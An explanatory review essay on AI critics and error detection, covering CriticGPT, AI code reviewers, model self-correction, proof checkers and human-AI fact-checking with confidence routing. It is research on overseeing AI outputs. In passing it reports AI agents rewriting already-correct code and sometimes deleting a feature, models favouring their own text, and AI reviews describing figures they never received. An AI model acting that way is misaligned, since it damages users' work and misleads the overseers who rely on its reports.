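McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored as flawless. Most did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

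The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that critiques quadruple the number of errors people find. Suppose the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, and that quarter contained all the problems that unassisted raters found. The unassisted raters would then also have found problems in 6/25, or 24%, of the flagged answers. The critic would have helped choose which answers to recheck, but reading its critiques would have added nothing. If the critic had instead flagged almost every answer, the whole difference would come from the critiques. A fair test would give the same flagged answers to a second group without the critiques.

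Some of the 24% may also be mistakes. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes mislabel an answer after seeing a hallucinated problem. Contractors also did not confirm a serious problem in the other 76% of flagged answers. I still think this is decent evidence that critics can direct people's attention well, because contractors confirmed a serious problem in about one in four flagged answers, compared with one in seventeen for an ordinary second look.

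### AI code review since 2025

CriticGPT saw a question and a short answer, but professional programmers mostly review *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a larger program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that CriticGPT was unsuitable for this in practice. OpenAI's newer reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than it did without them. So a critic with fixed information has to trade off finding more real problems against inventing fewer, but better information can help with both.

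For everyday use, OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall to get higher precision, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to report a problem only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. If *p* is the probability that the report is correct, *S* the cost it saves, *V* the cost of having a person verify it and *F* the harm from a false alarm, the condition is

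$$p \times S - V - (1-p) \times F > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose that verification takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A bug that would waste 300 minutes later is then worth reporting if the critic is at least 5% sure of it (15/310). A spelling mistake that would waste 6 minutes is worth reporting only if the critic is at least 94% sure (15/16). These invented figures show why one threshold for all problems would be a poor choice. When the critic's verdicts are used to train another model, OpenAI prefers the opposite balance and tolerates an over-sensitive critic to catch more mistakes.

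At OpenAI, programmers change the code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. This is at best a rough measure of precision, because some programmers will change harmless code just because it was flagged, and others will ignore correct comments. The share of errors the reviewer finds is harder to estimate. Trębacz and colleagues tested it on problems that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, so the test leaves out anything the earlier reviewer missed.

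Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar product, in which several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, recheck their findings to remove false ones, and rank the rest by severity. After Anthropic started using it internally, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. A person still has to approve the change.

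The 16% figure partly reflects how little time people spent on review, so the large rise to 54% doesn't show that people are poor at finding bugs. Anthropic's customers complained that overworked developers were skimming many pull requests, and the company describes review as a bottleneck at Anthropic too. The figure of less than 1% probably understates false alarms, since it leaves out wrong comments that engineers ignored without marking them.

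### Detection and false-alarm rates of current critics

The results of controlled tests are less favourable. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 code changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's original tests, but stricter tests and a later recheck of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The errors occurred naturally but were hard to find, since the original tests had missed them. The models could run code, and the researchers varied an "effort" setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

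| Model | Wrong changes rejected, low effort | Wrong changes rejected, high effort | Correct changes rejected, low effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% | 6% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% | 6% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% | 6% | 11% |

Even at high effort, the strongest of the three approved 45% of the wrong changes. Its reviews cost 12 cents each and typically took less than a minute, so a team could afford to run it on everything. But Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting reliably blocks wrong changes. They didn't test human reviewers, so their results don't show whether a programmer with 50 minutes would do better.

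The true detection rate may be higher because the labels are debatable. For 32 of the 55 changes labeled wrong, a model that re-examined them judged that the original request may not require the behavior the failing test checks. Some apparent misses could therefore be correct approvals. All three models did best on the few changes that clearly violated the request.

Other tests had higher detection rates and, in some cases, many more false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) compared eight models on scientific code with planted defects. Each model caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects (66% to 98%) and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects and rejected the most sound changes, the same pattern McAleese and colleagues saw in 2024.

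Automated critics of hardware designs lean even further towards rejection. According to *RTLReviewBench* (2026), they rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs. Requiring the critic to give its reasoning before its verdict helped most. *RTLReviewBench* also found that artificially created bugs had hidden some of the critics' misses, direct evidence that planted errors can make a critic look better than it is.

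The instructions probably explain some of the variation in false alarms. Shen and colleagues told their models to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and to treat complaints about style as feedback only. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers asked AI agents to "review and fix" changes that were already correct, a request that seems to imply something is broken. Two of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, altered the code in all 25 of their runs, and Fable deleted the new feature in five of these. The older and smaller Haiku 4.5 left the code alone in 9 of 25 runs. When the agents instead received reports from an external checker that had found nothing wrong, they left the code alone every time.

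Even a modest false-alarm rate can make a large share of rejections wrong when most code is correct. On the Django changes, Opus at high effort rejected 30 wrong changes and 2 correct ones, for a precision of 94%. If only 10% of changes were wrong, almost half of its rejections would be false alarms at the same detection and false-alarm rates. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) gives similar estimates for reviews of short functions. If 10% of the functions were faulty, 34.7% or 59.2% of the rejected functions would be correct, depending on which of two sets of reference labels is used. If 30% were faulty, these shares would drop to 12.1% and 27.3%.

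Information about the code's purpose can matter more to a critic's performance than the choice of model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested models on small functions that each contained one planted bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on whether someone could recognise the bug without specialist knowledge of the field. One function used the wrong method of interpolating a rate, but nothing in the code indicated which method the users needed. In all five runs, the critic questioned an assumption about sorting but declared the interpolation method correct. A human reviewer unfamiliar with the project would presumably have missed the bug too, though a colleague who knew the convention might have noticed it immediately.

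Critics that search for security holes vary just as widely. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) tested 24 model configurations and found that between 5.5% and 34.5% of their security reports were false. The models also typically overstated the severity of real problems, as McAleese and colleagues had already noticed in CriticGPT's critiques.

### Do people and AI reviewers report the same problems?

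Some researchers have compared AI reviewers with people by using people's existing comments as the answer key. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) collected 739 human suggestions on 240 pull requests and asked ChatGPT to review the same pull requests. ChatGPT proposed about 2.4 times as many changes as the people had, but found only 10% of the problems they had reported.

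Newer tools did no better on a different kind of text. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. Three AI reviewers each reproduced 1.3% to 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised and experts had validated. In 109 of the 139 cases where people and AI had reviewed the same AI-written file, people caught something the AI had missed.

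The AI reviewers' scores are very low, but they count only matches with the human comments, so an AI reviewer gets no credit for a real problem that people overlooked. People might also score badly if the AI's valid comments were the answer key. A fair comparison would also need a second group of people reviewing the same files. When two people checked the same hotel descriptions in Schmidtová and colleagues' study, they agreed on about a third of their marks at best, so even a good human reviewer would probably not reproduce most of another's comments. But I doubt this explains the whole gap, since 3.9% is far below a third.

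The content of the comments suggests a better explanation. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, 19.0% of the AI's comments were about formatting, compared with 2.8% of the human comments. Only 5.4% of the AI's comments were about missing content, compared with 24.6% of the human ones. A reviewer has to know what the project needs in order to notice that an instruction is missing or out of date, and much of that may not be written down. The interpolation bug presented the same difficulty.

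*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) also found that programmers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people but only 16.6% of those from AI agents. The 16.6% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 52.7%, which counts any code change that followed a comment, not just the adoption of a suggested edit. Part of the gap between people and AI may be social, since it is easier to ignore a program than a colleague. But adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human suggestions, so some of the reluctance was probably justified.

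AI reviewers have a clearer advantage in material that human reviewers don't check, such as code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the code behind a paper and found faults in the analysis. One wrote that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code, and that if the code was correct, the paper's core data were basically wrong. These scientists couldn't always confirm such findings themselves. One said they hadn't read all of the code, and another used Claude Code, an AI tool, to check the AI reviewer's findings.

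People often don't look at AI-written code either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests that AI agents had written and that had some recorded review. AI agents were the only reviewers of 57.6% of them, and people were the only reviewers of 8.1%, though people may read a change without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects. In the first quarter of 2024, the researchers detected no AI use in any pull request. By June 2026, the comment rate was 36% of that quarter's level on pull requests that used AI, and 46% on those with no sign of AI use. Longer or cleaner changes could account for some of the decline, but the human reviewer that a critic is compared with on such projects may have barely read the code.

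## Can a model find the errors in its own answers?

A developer can have a model review its own answer if nobody else is going to read it closely. In 2023, models often scored lower after reviewing their own reasoning. They have since become much better at finding errors, at least in text that researchers give them. They are still bad at finding mistakes that they would repeat if they started over, and catching those mostly requires help from outside the model.

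### How a model checks its own work

The most direct method is for a user or a program to send the answer back to the model and ask it to find any mistakes. The model then writes a critique that lists problems, often with a corrected version of the answer. OpenAI's critics do the same job but are specially trained for it. A critique usually points to a particular passage, so a person can check it fairly quickly. But the model may also invent a mistake, much as coding agents "fixed" programs that were already correct.

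Another option is a confidence score. The model can write out a percentage, or software can ask it whether the answer is true and record the probability it assigns to the word "true". Scores are *calibrated* if they match the success rate, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right. But a model that gets 80% of questions right and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and its scores don't help identify the wrong answers. Routing answers by confidence only works if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones.

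Software can also estimate confidence in an answer by asking a language model the same question many times and counting how often each answer comes up. The answers can vary because the model normally picks its words partly at random. For example, when asked ten times when Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, a model might answer 1911 six times, 1903 three times and 1921 once. The most common answer, 1911, has 60% agreement and is correct.

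Counting is harder when the answers are full sentences, since "She won it in 1911" and "The year was 1911" differ only in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sort the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, and a language model can make that judgment. *Semantic entropy* then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In its simplest form it is

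$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. If the ten answers about Curie all have different wording, treating each as a separate answer gives ln 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.90. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

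A model can also check its answer with a tool. It can search the web for a date, run a program on test inputs, or translate a proof into the language of a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if its rules allow every step.

### Why agreement can mislead

A model that mixes up Curie's two Nobel Prizes might answer 1903, the year of her physics prize, nine times out of ten. Agreement is then 90% and the entropy is 0.33, so by either measure this wrong answer looks more reliable than the right one did. Taking a thousand samples instead of ten would give a more precise estimate of how often the model answers 1903, but no new information about when Curie won the chemistry prize.

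So repetition catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next but misses those with a stable cause. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of both. It tested AI agents (models with tools) on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, once with web access and once without. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used the wrong starting data for one problem only when it had web access, and set up an equation slightly wrongly in another only when it didn't. Comparing the two attempts would have exposed both errors. But on a third problem, it drew a wrong conclusion both times about how fast an infinite series converges. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, twice asserted that one problem was equivalent to another when it wasn't. Two attempts under different conditions are a crude version of repeated sampling, but they show that some errors recur.

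A model may repeat a mistake because the wrong answer is familiar from its training data. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) sorts models' wrong answers in quantum field theory by cause. Weaker models mostly make conceptual errors. Stronger ones usually apply the right physics but sometimes give a well-known textbook result instead of the one the question asks for. If a textbook result is common enough in the training data to replace the right answer once, it will probably do so again.

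An outside check, such as running a program to see whether it crashes, can break this pattern because its result doesn't depend on how confident the model is. But the model still decides what to look up, which tests to run and how to interpret the results. One problem in *TheoPhysEval* required agents to adapt a published calculation from five dimensions to four. With web access, GLM and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used the published five-dimensional formulas, which don't hold in four. Opus's wrong starting data also came from a relevant paper, although the question had specified different data.

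Web access made little difference overall. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with it and 46 without, and Opus solved 46 either way. The agents could run code in both conditions, so this result doesn't show that tools in general are useless. Chandra and colleagues think the models had memorised large parts of the physics literature, so searching often added little new information.

### Early failures

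*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early test of self-correction. Models reviewed their answers and then answered again, without being told whether the first answer was right. On grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two.

A little algebra shows why a good model finds this hard. Let *a* be the accuracy before the review, *f* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy changes by

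$$(1-a)f - ab$$

so the review helps only if *f*/*b* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). At 95.5% accuracy, that ratio is about 21. GPT-4 would have had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. A model that starts at 50% only has to fix them at a higher rate than it spoils them.

Some earlier researchers had reported that self-correction worked. Huang and colleagues pointed out that these researchers had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. This keeps the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, so *b* is zero and accuracy cannot fall, but users with real questions have no answer key.

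These experiments measured correction, and a model may detect an error but replace it with another. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi et al., 2024) tested detection alone. Its benchmark, ReaLMistake, contains errors that models made naturally on tasks where people can agree whether an answer is wrong. The best models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, found few of the errors and did much worse than people. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts didn't help. The comparison somewhat favours people because the benchmark leaves out errors that human annotators can't agree on, but the models still missed many errors that people could see.

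Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, encouraged models to verify their algebra with Python and found that this barely improved the results. They said that people make similar calculation errors but often catch them on a second look.

### Tests with known errors since 2025

Recchia and colleagues' *FindTheFlaws* includes a small, incidental test of whether a model can find its own errors. To build the programming part, the researchers had GPT-4 put subtle bugs into correct programs, then asked it whether each faulty program worked. From a pool of 650, they selected 325 whose bugs GPT-4 had failed to notice, so it missed at least half of the bugs it had planted.

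Models improved quickly after that. OpenAI's o3-mini, a January 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers, flagged 98% of these faulty programs and 3.5% of the correct ones. Human programmers also flagged 98% of the faulty programs, and about 1% of the correct ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length first, flagged 58% of the faulty programs and 17.5% of the correct ones.

The medical part has natural errors, which GPT-4 Turbo made when it answered difficult exam questions. Here are the results for the 160 flawed and 62 correct answers:

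| Checker | Flawed answers flagged | Error correctly described | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 44% | 34% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 30% | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 54% | 5% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 66% | 0% |

The two stronger models did far better than the clinician. Differences in medical practice may partly explain the clinician's low score. The exam is American, while most of the clinicians in the project worked in Britain, and a clinician could lose credit for disagreeing with the exam's answer key. Recchia and colleagues removed the questions on which both of their clinicians disagreed with the key, but this wouldn't remove all such cases. They also suggest that several clinicians together might have done better than one.

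High detection rates sometimes came with many false alarms. On graduate-level science questions, o3-mini flagged 96% of the flawed solutions but also 45% of the sound ones. Models also did much worse than experts on Lojban, an invented language with few speakers, probably because a model can't recognise a broken rule if it hasn't learned the rule.

Most of these tests measure how well a model judges someone else's solution, which isn't quite self-evaluation. They still show that o3-mini and Claude 3.7 had much of the necessary skill by early 2025. A more recent audit of scientific reviewing shows that a model with that skill may not use it when it reads something.

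Alharbi (2026, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*) had two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Alharbi had planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. Some were contradictory numbers, such as an abstract claiming a 2.5× speed-up when the results gave 2.25×. Others reversed a conclusion or the direction of a trend, misdescribed figures, or exaggerated a result, for example by changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to a claim that the method surpassed all of them. Each altered paper still contained the evidence that contradicted its planted errors, so a careful reader could find them.

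The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper.

| Model and material | Ordinary request | Told to cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

The added instruction listed several of the things Alharbi had altered, including numbers in the abstract and descriptions of figures, so a more general request to be careful might have helped less. Still, adding it took almost no effort and nearly doubled detection. The model had evidently missed some of the errors at first because it hadn't looked for them.

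Detection depended heavily on the kind of error. Pixtral found about 70% of invalid statistical claims, such as a result described as significant with a p-value of 0.08 (the usual threshold is 0.05). A reader can spot this kind of error within one sentence. But neither model found any reversed trends under the ordinary request, and Qwen found only 1% to 3% of the contradictory numbers. To catch those errors, a reviewer has to compare passages that may be many pages apart. Including the figures lowered detection, and about half of the reviews written without figures described figures the model had never received.

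The models' scores were no more useful as a warning. On a ten-point scale, human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to clearly rejected papers, 5.4 to borderline ones and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones. When given the papers without figures, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2, so they rated the rejected papers higher than people rated the accepted ones. Alharbi also had Qwen, one of the two models, act as an editor and decide whether to accept each paper after reading it and a pair of reviews. This added no measurable improvement, since Qwen's decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a simple rule that accepted any paper with an average model score of at least 6.

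Stated authorship made no real difference. Alharbi labelled some copies with famous universities and others with invented, obscure ones. Qwen's average score was 7.44 with the famous names, 7.38 with the obscure ones and 7.43 with no names, and detection didn't change significantly either.

The 12% figure may not apply to current models, because Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large were well behind the best models by 2026. Pixtral also proposed the planted errors and judged whether each review had found them, although people who checked 63 of its judgments agreed with 92% of them. No people looked for the same errors, so the audit doesn't show whether conference reviewers would have caught more, and they might well overlook a wrong number in an abstract too.

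### Do models share blind spots or favour their own text?

A model may recognise an error elsewhere but miss it in its own answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 models often corrected an error in the user's message but continued past the same error in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but needed a cue to check their answers, which fits Alharbi's result for the cross-checking instruction.

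Models can also be biased towards their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to rate their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the stronger this preference became. Moving an answer into a new conversation and hiding who wrote it may therefore not fully remove the bias, because the model can still recognise its own style. Preferring one good summary to another is different from overlooking a factual error, but the finding is another reason to be wary of a model's approval of its own work.

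Having a different company's model do the checking helps less than one might hope, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models also often agreed on wrong answers in the audit of cybersecurity benchmarks.

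Without web access, three models from three companies (Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek) all made the same mistake on the physics problem that called for a four-dimensional calculation. They computed the lengths of shortest paths when they needed the areas of smallest surfaces. In the simplest version of the problem, which has three dimensions, the "surface" is a curve, so the two calculations are the same. If the models were following that familiar case, asking one of them to check another would have helped little. Astra and Opus solved the problem, so a stronger checker could have caught the mistake. But no other model solved the one problem Astra failed to solve, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve and depended partly on a loose reading of the question.

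### Evidence from physics and mathematics

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues at first marked Astra wrong on several problems it had solved correctly. When they went back to the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the physicists' solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

Astra solved the problems independently rather than reviewing the experts' work, and the researchers then checked where its answers differed from the experts'. This can be a very good way to find errors, but it would have missed any problem on which Astra and the expert agreed on a wrong answer. Someone also has to work out who is right when they disagree. Without web access, Astra wrongly rejected two sound problems as impossible to solve, and a researcher who trusted it would have thrown them out. Ansari and colleagues used physicists for this step.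 In two of the benchmarks the team examined, the physicists repaired faulty questions where they could, for instance by adding a missing boundary condition.

A mistake in mathematics is especially harmful when other results depend on it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction. GLM had a similar failure in the physics test, where an early sign error spread through a set of linked problems. Largely because of this error, GLM solved only 21 problems with web access, compared with 26 without.

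OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, while others only clarified assumptions, and one updated a citation. The three withdrawals, 0.4% of the manuscripts, cover only problems found within a day, so they do not establish the overall error rate. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

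It is unclear who or what found the sign error. The episode is a success for human review if an outside mathematician found it, or a late success for self-evaluation if OpenAI's own model did. Either way, OpenAI did not catch the error before publication.

A proof checker would probably have caught the sign error. About 45% of the 722 papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and a sign error serious enough to invalidate an argument would normally produce such a step. So the faulty argument presumably had no complete machine-checked proof, or the proof that was checked was for a different statement from the one in the manuscript.

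That second possibility is the main weakness of proof checkers. Lean establishes that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to confirm that it means what the mathematician intended. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems that produced 4,833 findings, all in material that had passed the machine's checks. Some of the theorems were vacuous, meaning that their assumptions could never hold, which made them true but uninformative. If a model writes both the proof and the formal statement, it can misread the problem and then correctly prove the wrong theorem. In that case, a reviewer can skip the thousands of lines of proof but still has to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

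## Do people and automated critics find more errors together?

People working with an AI usually do better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Since that is now often the AI, adding a person can lower accuracy. Some pairings do better than either the person or the AI alone. In the clearest example, people judged only the sentences an AI fact-checker was unsure about.

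### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers converted every result into Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

$$g = \frac{\text{average score of people with AI} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

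People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). If the standard deviation is ten points, these differences are 6.4 and 2.3 points. Part of the deficit may be a statistical artefact, since the higher of two noisy scores tends to be slightly inflated by luck.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments found both patterns using the same screen, the same pool of participants and an AI with 73% accuracy on each task. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%.

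Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If people and the AI made their errors independently, both would be wrong on about 5% of the birds and 12% of the reviews. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would then score 95% on birds and 88% on reviews. Those scores are 14 or 15 points above whichever of the two was better alone, so both tasks offered about the same room for improvement. Yet people working with the AI scored nine points above that baseline on birds and four points below it on reviews.

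Losses were typical when people chose between fixed options, and judging whether an answer is right is one such task. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were older and simpler than chatbots, but the pattern has held up since. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover experiments with generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experimenters never measured the AI alone and so couldn't tell whether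 the pair beat both. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual numbers may be wrong. Pairs did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the work, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

The teams of people and CriticGPT are harder to classify because their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented problems. A single accuracy score avoids that ambiguity, but it doesn't show whether a gain comes from finding more errors or raising fewer false alarms.

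### Sending the uncertain answers to people

Confidence-based routing divides the work between people and AI without asking anyone to judge when to trust the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested it at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A sentence might say, for example, that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Any errors were Gemini's own. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the reference label.

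The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Software ran it 50 times on every sentence, threw out badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with that verdict.

The human reviewers were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online studies. Jain and colleagues selected them for general competence, not for skill at checking facts. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual reviewers on 75.1%. Taking a majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, which is still below the AI.)

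The researchers then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority vote for the other 280 sentences:

| Sentences | Number | AI accuracy | Accuracy of human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| Confidence 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The figures in the top row follow from the other two rows. Both parties found the uncertain sentences harder, but the AI's accuracy fell by about 32 points and people's by only about 11. The gain from routing is

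$$\text{share sent to people} \times (\text{people's accuracy on it} - \text{AI's accuracy on it})$$

On the 280 sentences, people were 10.8 points more accurate, which gave about 30 more correct labels. Across all 1,918 sentences, that raises accuracy by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%, so routing achieved complementarity.

The 30 additional correct labels took about 61 hours of human review, or about two hours each. The routed sentences needed about 1,540 ratings, at 5.5 per sentence, and reviewers completed about 25 ratings an hour. Having people rate everything would have taken almost seven times as long and given a worse result than the AI alone.

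Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold after seeing how each threshold performed on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

### Which kinds of help improved people's verdicts?

If people are to judge the sentences that the AI finds hard, it isn't obvious that they should see the AI's work. Jain and colleagues compared ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. Here are three of the groups, scored by individual verdicts on the 280 uncertain sentences:

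| What reviewers saw | Accuracy where AI was right | Accuracy where AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. It means that reviewers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much worse on sentences the AI had misjudged than people who saw no AI output, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. The same reviewers did better than any other group in the table on sentences the AI had judged correctly, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

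The AI was wrong on about 111 of the 280 sentences and right on about 169. An average reviewer working alone would correct 68 of the AI's errors but wrongly change 49 of its correct verdicts. With search results and quotations, the reviewer would correct 71 errors and wrongly change 35 correct verdicts, so the quotations helped mainly on sentences the AI had judged correctly. With the reasoning and verdict as well, the reviewer would wrongly change only 24 correct verdicts but would correct only 50 errors.

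The best kind of help therefore also depends on how often the AI is right. If the effects in the table held for other sentences, showing the reasoning and verdict would beat showing only the evidence once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. It was right about 92% of the time on the sentences where it was confident, so a test on the full set could easily have favoured showing everything. But people aren't needed for those sentences, because the AI does better on its own. A designer who plans to use routing should therefore test the help on the sentences routed to people.

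Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7% overall), although reviewers with this version took the longest. Another group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. These reviewers scored 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below people working alone. Showing both sides avoided over-reliance but didn't help where the AI was right. This was a weak test of debate because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. The two arguments together were also twice as long as any other version, and some people may have ignored them.

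The advantage of showing evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. If showing evidence had no effect, a difference this large from the unaided group would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.023). But with nine kinds of help to compare, the chance that at least one would look this good is closer to 20%.

Paying reviewers for accuracy didn't stop them from relying too much on the AI. Some reviewers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among those without AI help, this bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But even with the bonus, reviewers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were less accurate on those sentences than reviewers without AI help.

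### What changed with practice

The individual groups were too small for majority votes, so Jain and colleagues ran the evidence version again with 264 people. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, about 67 more than the AI labeled correctly. Routing with these votes reached 91.3% overall, compared with 89.3% with unaided votes.

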